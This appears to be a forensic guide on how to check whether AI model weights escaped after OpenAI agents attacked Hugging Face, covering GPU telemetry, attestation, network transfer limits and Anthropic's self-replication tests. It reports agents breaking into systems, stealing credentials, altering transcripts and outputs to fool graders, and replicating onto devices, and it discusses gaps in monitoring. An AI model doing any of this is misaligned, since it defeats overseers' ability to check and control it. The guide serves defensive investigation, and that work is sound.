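### The records investigators used

Hugging Face's best evidence came from outside its own network. The agents had taken over someone else's sandbox on the cloud service Modal and used it as a base. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that sandbox. It used them to reconstruct about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13, which it matched to its own platform logs. The true number is probably higher, since Hugging Face recovered only part of the agents' logs. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the passage describing this reconstruction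 at length.

Much of the recovered material was encrypted. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators could read after reproducing the agents' key. This is a good reason to keep raw logs even when a first search finds nothing.

OpenAI relied on the transcripts of its models' runs and on files it had saved from an outside storage account that the agents used. It also invited in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI, which drew mainly on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

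Those transcripts are not fully reliable for matching an agent's commands to GPU activity. In roughly 7% of those evaluated, the agent had made the transcript show a different command from the one that ran, though always on a small scale. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if the log correctly recorded what the agent submitted while the machine ran something else. An investigator would then need the machine's own process records to find out what ran.

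The outside investigation also had a narrow scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says it covered July 7 to 13. Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13, and that nearly all the transcripts they read date from July 7 or later. Both periods ended six days before agents gained root on the Artifactory machine and administrator rights over the research cluster. The scope excluded the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure and OpenAI's own investigation.

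### Did the weights leave?

OpenAI describes what it did with the weights after the incident but doesn't say whether anyone had already copied them. By July 23, its staff had reported that all workloads using this family of research models were shut down, and OpenAI had locked the weights. It later moved the affected checkpoints to restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations. It also began changing the encryption keys, though new keys don't protect a copy that someone has already decrypted.

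On July 29, OpenAI found and shut down one more checkpoint from the same family. The checkpoint had been getting little traffic. Even on its own hardware, the company took another six days to find them all. Memory readings could help with such a search, because a model with few users takes up as much GPU memory as a busy one.

The blog post *…but have the weights left the server?* called on OpenAI to show that no copy the model had made of itself was running on someone else's computer. The blogger didn't think such a copy was very likely, but argued that the public should ask for this evidence after every escape and that independent experts should be able to judge it.

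OpenAI (2026) announced on July 28 that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company had quarantined the weights and was tightening access to them. None of the available sources, including these two statements, the technical report and Hugging Face's disclosure, says whether a copy of the weights left OpenAI or ran elsewhere.

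There are good reasons to think no copy of the model's weights got out. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. The model also normally runs on separate servers from the sandbox that holds an agent's tools. The largest file whose size OpenAI gives was a 731 MB dataset. The 55.6 GB checkpoint of Qwen3.6-27B is 76 times as large, and OpenAI's research model is almost certainly larger still. However, the agents read hundreds of secrets on July 19, and OpenAI names only a few of the systems those secrets gave access to.

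A comment under the blog post argues that anyone with more than 100 GB of GPU memory would probably notice a stranger's model using it. The breach gives reason to doubt this. Hugging Face's security tools raised signals during the attack, but according to noze, nobody connected them in time.

GPU telemetry from the two companies couldn't establish whether the model had been copied to another machine, because it could only show whether the model ran on theirs. A copy run elsewhere would have left traces on a server that nobody has identified. Network records are more useful, since a complete copy can't leave over connections that carried less data than its size.

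The investigator has to allow for quantization. The smallest published version of Qwen3.6-27B is about an eighth of the original's size. At that ratio, a hypothetical 1 TB checkpoint would shrink to 125 GB. If all the systems that could read the checkpoint sent out less than that in total to all destinations, then no copy of that size left through them. Hugging Face reasoned similarly when it used network flow logs (records of which machines exchanged data, when and how much) to rule out bulk extraction from one of its internal databases. That finding doesn't cover OpenAI's weights, but OpenAI could publish the same kind of figure for them.

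### Containment and preservation

Hugging Face had rebuilt its compromised machines by July 16. OpenAI reinstalled its own after July 19 and began rebuilding the whole cluster, including its database and storage. Rebuilding is sensible because an intruder with root may have left a way back in, but on a GPU server it also destroys much of the evidence that a model was loaded.

| Record | After a reboot | After a rebuild on the same hardware | After replacing a cloud machine |
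|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of GPU memory | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Driver accounting records | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| DCGM samples not yet collected | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Logs, scripts and caches on disk | Usually kept | Lost unless copied | Lost unless someone saved the disk |
| Running time stored on the card | Kept | Kept | On a card that may now serve another customer |
| Readings on a monitoring server | Kept until they expire | Kept until they expire | Kept until they expire |

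The most serious loss is the contents of GPU memory, the only item in the table that could include the loaded weights. NVIDIA's cuda-checkpoint tool, built for pausing jobs, can move a process's GPU memory into host memory, where other software can save it. But the tool relies on the driver of a machine that the intruder may control.

On July 5, OpenAI's responders took the compromised Artifactory server offline and preserved its storage before rebuilding it. But the saved storage could help only once someone had read it, and the responders didn't yet understand the significance of the agents' messages when OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7. Agents were back on the internet at 12:06 a.m. on July 8.

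Leaving evidence in place was dangerous too. On July 19, agents running a different model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's cache, and used them to regain administrator access. Responders should copy such evidence to separate storage, then remove it from the live system.

A reasonable compromise is to cut the machine's network connections, leave its power on, collect the records and then rebuild. Saving the nvidia-smi output, the accounting list and the DCGM samples takes little time, but copying GPU memory takes longer. Eight 80 GB cards hold 640 GB, which takes about eight and a half minutes to copy at 10 gigabits per second. The agents' control script on Hugging Face's machines fetched new commands every five seconds, so with an open connection it could have fetched commands about 100 more times during the copy.

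Cutting the connection also stops Prometheus from collecting readings, so someone has to export the later samples from DCGM before the rebuild.

The monitoring database needs to be copied just as early. METR's investigators first arrived at OpenAI on the evening of July 29. At Prometheus's default retention, nearly all readings from July 7 to 13 would have expired by then unless someone had saved a copy. OpenAI doesn't give its own retention settings. METR has called for broader independent investigations of such incidents and acknowledges that they could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A snapshot taken on the first day would keep the GPU readings available to those investigators.

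### What administrator rights do to an empty record

An administrator controls the operating system and the driver, and therefore every record the machine makes about itself. For example, according to NVIDIA's manuals, administrators can switch accounting mode off and clear its records.

This does more damage to an empty record than to one that shows a load. An intruder who wants to avoid notice has little reason to invent a 52 GiB process, so such a record is still fairly good evidence. A record that shows nothing could now mean that nothing happened or that someone removed it. The change in the odds of a load is

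factor = *h* + (1 − *h*) × *m*

where *h* is the chance that the intruder hid the load and *m* is the chance that working monitoring would have missed it anyway. The formula assumes that an idle machine would always produce an empty record.

Readings taken every 30 seconds can't miss a two-minute load, so *m* is zero and a clean series rules the load out. If there is a 20% chance that an intruder hid the load, the factor rises from 0 to 0.2, and the clean series only divides the odds by five. For a 10-second run, *m* is two thirds, and the same chance of tampering raises the factor from 0.67 to 0.73. The compromise makes little difference to the short run because the readings were already weak evidence, so it mainly weakens the exclusions that would otherwise be strongest.

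The July incident offers some guidance on *h*. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs, nearly always to fool automated graders. It found little sign that they tried to thwart human reviewers, and it reports no tampering with hardware telemetry. But these agents weren't trying to hide a copied model, and an agent that was trying to might behave differently.

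### Who controls each record

An investigator can sort the records by asking who could have changed them.

| Who controls it | Typical records | What the GPU server's administrator can affect |
|---|---|---|
| The machine itself | nvidia-smi output, accounting records, serving logs, system log | All of it, past and present |
| A separate monitoring server | Stored GPU readings, forwarded logs | New readings, but not those already stored |
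| The hypervisor or cloud provider | Machine start and stop times, network flows, billing | Normally nothing directly |
| Power or management hardware | Power draw, temperatures, switch-on times | Nothing at a separate power meter; sometimes the settings of a management controller |

Out-of-band records are made by systems that the monitored machine's operating system does not control. The power equipment can produce them, and so can the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines on a physical server.

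These boundaries hold only if the intruder has no other credentials. At OpenAI, the agents used stolen credentials to create load balancers in the company's cloud account, which exposed some internal systems to internet traffic. An intruder with that access may also be able to change which logs the account keeps. The intruder should not be able to reach the cloud provider's own billing and hardware records, so an investigator should request them separately.

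Power records are hard to alter from inside a server, but they are crude. By Vadari's figures for the H100, eight cards draw about 576 watts with no program on them and 976 watts when each holds an idle context. At their limit of 700 watts each, they draw 5,600 watts. A meter on the server's power supply would easily show an afternoon of heavy use, but one card holding an idle model adds only about 50 watts, which a change in fan speed could mask.

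Many servers also have a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that monitors the hardware and can switch the machine on or off. It can often read the temperature and power of data-center GPUs without going through the operating system, but it doesn't list GPU processes or identify a model. The server's administrator can sometimes change the controller's settings, so a meter elsewhere in the rack is more independent.

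### What makes a record more trustworthy

Readings sent off the machine before the intruder arrived are the safest, provided the investigator dates the arrival correctly. On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and the agents took the tool's sensor credentials at 14:43, so the theft can't explain the alert. But agents had already run commands inside an earlier installation of Artifactory on June 29. An investigator who dated the whole compromise from July 19 would place too much trust in the records from the 20 days before the alert.

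On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files it had saved from the outside storage account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. It had also found the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server. Because each company had worked from its own evidence, the match strongly supported a connection.

If Prometheus, a dashboard and a cloud archive all get their figures from the same exporter, an error or alteration there will appear in all three, so they don't count as separate evidence. A power meter would provide an independent check. Suppose the GPU counters show eight idle cards for four hours, while the meter shows that the server used 12 kWh more than usual in that time. That is an extra 3 kW on average, more than the server's processors and fans would normally add, so the GPU readings need an explanation.

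Missing readings can be evidence too. If an exporter normally fails for one hour in a 30-day month, the chance that it is down in any particular hour is 1 in 720. If an intruder who loaded a model would have caused a gap 20% of the time, a gap in exactly the suspected hour multiplies the odds that an intruder loaded one by 0.2 × 720, or 144. The investigator first has to rule out maintenance and the incident response, since disconnecting a server to contain an attack produces the same gap. Prometheus stores whether each collection attempt succeeded, so the investigator can at least tell when contact stopped.

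Append-only storage accepts new records but prevents anyone from changing or deleting old ones before a set date. Some systems also include in each batch of records a cryptographic hash of the previous batch. Changing an old batch would then require changing the hashes in every later one, so an investigator who has a recent hash from another source can detect the change. These measures preserve what the server sent, but an intruder who already controlled the server could have sent false readings.

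### What GPU attestation certifies

Attestation is a way for a device to prove its identity and software state to someone who doesn't trust the machine it sits in. NVIDIA offers it on the H100 and later data-center GPUs as part of confidential computing, a mode that protects data on the card from the host machine. NVIDIA's documentation describes a check with four steps:

1. The verifier sends the GPU a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
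2. The GPU returns a report with that number and a set of measurements, which are hashes of its firmware and configuration. It signs the report with a key unique to the card.
3. The verifier traces the signature back to a certificate from NVIDIA and checks that NVIDIA hasn't revoked it.
4. The verifier compares the measurements with the reference values that NVIDIA publishes for that firmware and driver version.

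A card that passes attestation is a genuine NVIDIA GPU with approved firmware and the expected security settings, and an administrator on the host can't forge the signature. But the measurements don't cover the weights in GPU memory or the programs using them, so a card could produce the same result with Qwen, stolen weights or nothing loaded. The report also describes the card only at the time of the verifier's request and doesn't record earlier processes.

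Attestation also does not make ordinary telemetry trustworthy. The GPU signs its attestation report but not the memory and utilization figures in nvidia-smi, which still pass through the driver and the operating system. Confidential computing can leave an investigator with less telemetry, because NVIDIA disables the GPU's performance counters in the full version so that others can't use them to infer private data.

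Identifying the model requires a wider check. Recent Intel and AMD server processors can attest to the software a protected virtual machine started with. If that software includes a program that accepts only weights with a particular hash, a verifier can conclude which model the machine was configured to run. The operator has to set this up in advance, and someone running stolen weights has no reason to do so.

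## When the monitored GPUs show nothing: Anthropic's test of copies on consumer devices

Even a complete, unaltered set of GPU readings covers only the cards it came from. If those cards show no load, the model may never have run, or it may have run on other hardware. In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a test in which a language model ran on inexpensive television boxes. These boxes have no data-center GPU and no DCGM, so a model running on them would leave none of the GPU records an investigator normally looks for.

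### What Anthropic tested

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether a model could spread across consumer devices and take its weights along. Both work on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities. They studied the parts of the problem in separate experiments, none of which combined them all.

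Anthropic bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each and networked them to test whether consumer devices could run a capable model. It divided Gemma4-26B-A4B, an open-weight Google model with 26 billion parameters, among the boxes. Each box held two layers, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026). Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second, so a 20-token reply would take 51 seconds and a 1,000-token reply 43 minutes. A newsletter, *Your RTX 3090 Doesn't Send Policy Change Emails*, reports 119 tokens per second for the same model on a single gaming card, about 300 times as fast.

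Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* puts each box's memory at 4 GB, while Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* puts it at between 1 and 4 GB. At 16 bits each, the weights would take 52 GB, or nearly 3.5 GB per box, so the researchers probably used a quantized copy.

Another experiment tested whether Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, could set up a model server on unfamiliar hardware. It succeeded on eight of nine types. The hardware included Apple computers, servers with Intel Xeon processors, a TPU (Google's own AI chip) and AMD's MI300X, none of which nvidia-smi or DCGM can read. When later copies inherited notes from earlier attempts, the success rate rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%. Such notes could help an investigator, because they describe what the model did and it has to store or send them somewhere.

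The researchers tested spreading on eight simulated Android devices instead of TV boxes. They ran the devices on Google's cloud in a sealed network and left a debugging port on each one open without a password. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. Tom's Hardware explains that GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and installed the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on each device rather than copying itself. GPU records from that server could have shown that a very large model was running, but not the copies of Llama on the devices.

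### What Anthropic leaves uncertain

Zhou and Freeman describe the spreading results as an upper bound on real-world success, because they made the break-in trivial. They also write "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator", which Saxton (2026) quotes in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*. The models that can complete the whole sequence are too big for the devices, and the models that fit can't complete it reliably. Even at 4 bits per weight, GLM-5.2 would need 372 GB, the total memory of 93 boxes with 4 GB each.

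Anthropic projects that models of up to 30 billion parameters will reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. The projection relies on an index of general ability, so it is only indirect evidence about this task. Speed would remain a problem, since the researchers estimate that setting up a model on a new device at the TV boxes' speed would take 28 to 51 hours for Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours for the Gemma model.

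Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw a hint of "vendor exaggeration" in the post, according to Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs*. Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who studies botnets (networks of hijacked devices), said in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that he expects self-replicating models to appear, but he objected to using the term for this test, partly because the researchers split the model across devices. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said in Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) that nobody yet knows how likely the scenario is.

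An investigator can use the TV-box result without settling that argument. It shows that a 26-billion-parameter model can run, though slowly, on devices that GPU monitoring doesn't cover, and a person could create the same setup by hand.

### What an empty GPU record leaves open

An empty record supports the conclusion that no load big enough and long enough to register happened on these cards between these dates. It doesn't rule out smaller or shorter loads, or loads on other cards or at other times. The table lists the main remaining possibilities and the records that could test each one.

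| Where or when the model may have run | Records to seek |
|---|---|
| A processor without a GPU | CPU load, ordinary memory use, disk reads, server power |
| Another maker's accelerator | That maker's monitoring data, cloud bills, power |
| A machine outside the monitored set | Equipment inventory, cloud bills, network transfers, power |
| A monitored card, between two readings | Energy counter, averaged counters, accounting records, process logs |
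| A monitored card, before the oldest surviving reading | Archives, backups, job reports, cloud bills |

On another maker's accelerator, the weights take the same amount of memory, although the overhead differs. On a recent Mac, the CPU and GPU share memory, so an investigator should look at the whole machine's memory use.

Cloud bills help in several of these cases because companies often keep them for years, long after the GPU readings have expired. A bill normally shows the type of machine and the hours it ran, and it may also show how much data left the provider's network. It doesn't show which model ran, and a bill for a machine rented through someone else's account won't be in the company's records.

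A model may also have run on several machines at once. *Cascadia* (2026), a paper on AI infrastructure, lists programs that do this: Petals divides a model among volunteers' graphics cards over the internet, and prima.cpp and TPI-LLM use low-powered home devices. An investigator who found one of Anthropic's 15 boxes would have found only two of the model's layers, which might be enough to identify the model but not to answer a prompt.

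A run is more likely to fall between two readings on faster hardware. A fast GPU can load a small model, answer and finish within 30 seconds. The TV boxes in Anthropic's test would need more than 50 seconds for a 20-token reply, and days for the set-up. Even hourly readings would probably catch activity that slow, but most owners of TV boxes don't take any readings.

### How fast a model runs without a GPU

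A processor can run any of these models if it has enough memory, but memory bandwidth limits its decode speed, as it does on a GPU:

maximum steps per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per step

Assume an ordinary server processor with a bandwidth of 300 GB per second, about what eight channels of DDR5-4800 memory provide on paper. For a 27-billion-parameter model at 16 bits,

300 ÷ 54 = 5.6 steps per second.

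For a single conversation, that is at most 5.6 tokens per second, or a 1,000-token reply in about three minutes. The H100 in the earlier decode calculation has 11 times the bandwidth and can generate at most 62 tokens per second. The server is slow but usable, so an idle GPU doesn't rule out a model of this size running on the same machine's CPU.

Larger models are much less practical:

| Model | Memory for weights (GB) | Read per step (GB) | Maximum tokens per second |
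|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters, 16-bit | 54 | 54 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, Lna-Lab's 4-bit copy | 19.7 | 19.7 | 15 |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B, 16-bit | 52 | about 8 | about 37 |
| Llama-3.1-405B, 16-bit | 810 | 810 | 0.37 |

The Llama model would need 810 GB of memory, more than most ordinary servers have, and would still run no faster than Gemma did on Anthropic's TV boxes. Gemma is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about four billion parameters for each token, so its maximum speed is much higher. Memory capacity is the firmer limit for such models.

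If memory is too small to hold the model, a program can read the weights from disk for each token. With a drive that reads 7 GB per second, also an assumed figure, a 54 GB model would take nearly eight seconds per token. The disk-read counters would stay near their maximum throughout, so a long run would be hard to miss if anyone recorded them.

Prefill, the stage in which the model reads the prompt, is slow because it requires so much computation. It takes roughly two operations per weight for each token, so a 10,000-token prompt takes about 540 trillion operations with a 27-billion-parameter model. A processor that sustained 5 trillion operations per second would need 108 seconds. An investigator should therefore look for minutes of heavy load across many processor cores, followed by a longer period of heavy memory traffic.

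As on a GPU, investigators can check a witness's account against the ceiling. Without speculative decoding, a 16-bit, 27-billion-parameter model on this server could write at most about 20,000 tokens of a single document in an hour.

Some programs, including llama.cpp by default, map the checkpoint file into ordinary memory instead of copying it. Linux can then count the weights as cached file data, so a chart of "used" memory may hardly rise. The memory figure for the process itself is the better one to check because it normally includes the parts of the file that are in memory.

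Small models avoid most of these limits but are less capable. Another newsletter, *Newsroom Test*, reports that a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 runs on a 16 GB laptop without a GPU. The weights would need 24 GB at 16 bits, so this copy must be quantized. Saxton ran a one-billion-parameter, 768 MB model on a small home computer with 4 GB of memory and gave it three devices to control. The model tried to switch on a garage light that didn't exist. This is one informal test, but it fits Anthropic's finding that models small enough for cheap devices still make too many mistakes to spread reliably.

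### Would anyone notice the transfer?

Experts disagree about how visible the transfer of weights to another machine would be. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist who commented on Palisade's experiments, argues that sending 100 GB through a company's network for every newly hacked machine would be far too easy to notice. In remarks that Futurism reprints, he compares it to walking through a china shop "swinging around a ball and chain". He expects even a medium level of monitoring to make a real attack much harder than the experiments.

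O'Reilly's figure is close to the 119 GB of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the larger model in Palisade's tests. Air and colleagues also succeeded with Qwen3.6-27B, whose original checkpoint is about half that size. Anthropic's scenario involves models of 30 billion parameters or fewer on household devices that rarely have any security monitoring.

The table gives transfer times at 482 megabits per second, the average bandwidth that Nokia Deepfield (2026), Nokia's network-analysis business, reports for hijacked North American devices in the second quarter of 2025.

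| Copy | Size (GB) | Transfer time |
|---|---|---|
| Saxton's one-billion-parameter model | 0.77 | 13 seconds |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B at 4 bits | 13 | 3.6 minutes |
| Qwen3.6-27B, original | 55.6 | 15 minutes |
| O'Reilly's example | 100 | 28 minutes |
| GLM-5.2 at 16 bits | 1,488 | 6.9 hours |

A transfer is easier to spot on a machine that normally sends little data. An extra 100 GB is obvious in the records of a server that usually sends 1 GB a day, but it adds only 5% to the traffic of one that sends 2 TB of backups every night.

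Tom's Hardware argues that a divided model would also be easy to detect because its parts have to communicate constantly, but they would probably exchange much less data than this suggests. When each machine holds a few whole layers, it sends only one list of numbers per token. If Gemma's lists had 5,120 two-byte numbers, like those of Qwen3.6-27B, each link between boxes would carry 10 KB per token. At 0.39 tokens per second, that is 4 KB per second, far less than a video stream. A 10,000-token prompt would add about 100 MB per link. The pattern of traffic may be easier to recognize than its volume, since TV boxes don't normally send one another small messages for days.

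O'Reilly is probably right about large models on well-monitored networks, but many company networks contain devices that nobody watches closely. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the security firm Infoblox found nearly 25% of its customers had looked up an internet address connected with Kimwolf, a botnet made up mostly of Android TV boxes. Records of such lookups can point to devices that GPU monitoring would never include, though a lookup doesn't prove an infection.

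Home devices are harder to investigate from outside. Nokia Deepfield reports that many sit behind equipment that hides their addresses, so internet scans can't find them. An internet provider can still see its customers' traffic. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that during the earlier Mirai botnet, 92% of infections were cleared within 14 days when providers quarantined the infected customers, compared with 74% when customers received no notice.

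An investigator also doesn't need the transfer to have been noticed at the time. If a company kept complete records of how much data it sent, someone can add them up months later. The result matters most when the weights are private, because a copy then has to leave a machine that holds them. Zhou and Freeman point out that a replicator could download public weights again from a public source, so the first machine might send almost nothing.

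### How far an empty record should lower belief

Coverage here means the probability that the GPU record would show the run if the run had happened. With *p* for the investigator's belief before looking at the record and *c* for coverage,

belief after an empty record = *p* × (1 − *c*) ÷ (1 − *p* × *c*)

All the probabilities below are assumed for illustration.

| Belief before | After an empty record, 95% coverage | After an empty record, 40% coverage |
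|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2% | 13% |
| 50% | 4.8% | 37.5% |
| 80% | 17% | 71% |

If an investigator starts at even odds and the monitored GPUs show nothing, they can nearly dismiss the claim at 95% coverage. At 40% coverage, the claim still has more than a one-in-three chance of being true, and someone with strong evidence from elsewhere should hardly change their mind.

Coverage is the probability that a copy of the model, if one ran, used a monitored GPU. A company that monitors 950 of its 1,000 GPUs can put its coverage at 95% only if the copy had to run on one of those 1,000 and was equally likely to run on any of them. A copy on a rented server would have used none of them.

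A better estimate multiplies three probabilities. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the run would have been on a monitored card, a 75% chance that the readings from that time still exist, and a two-thirds chance that the run lasted long enough to appear in them. Coverage is then

0.80 × 0.75 × 0.67 = 0.40.

To reach 95%, the three would have to average more than 98%.

An investigator can use the same figures to decide where to look next. Unmonitored hardware, expired readings and short runs each account for 20 points of the uncovered 60%. Suppose cloud bills and network records would reveal nine in ten runs on unmonitored hardware. Checking them raises total coverage from 40% to 58%. If they show nothing either, an investigator who first put the chance of a run at 50% would now put it at about 30%.
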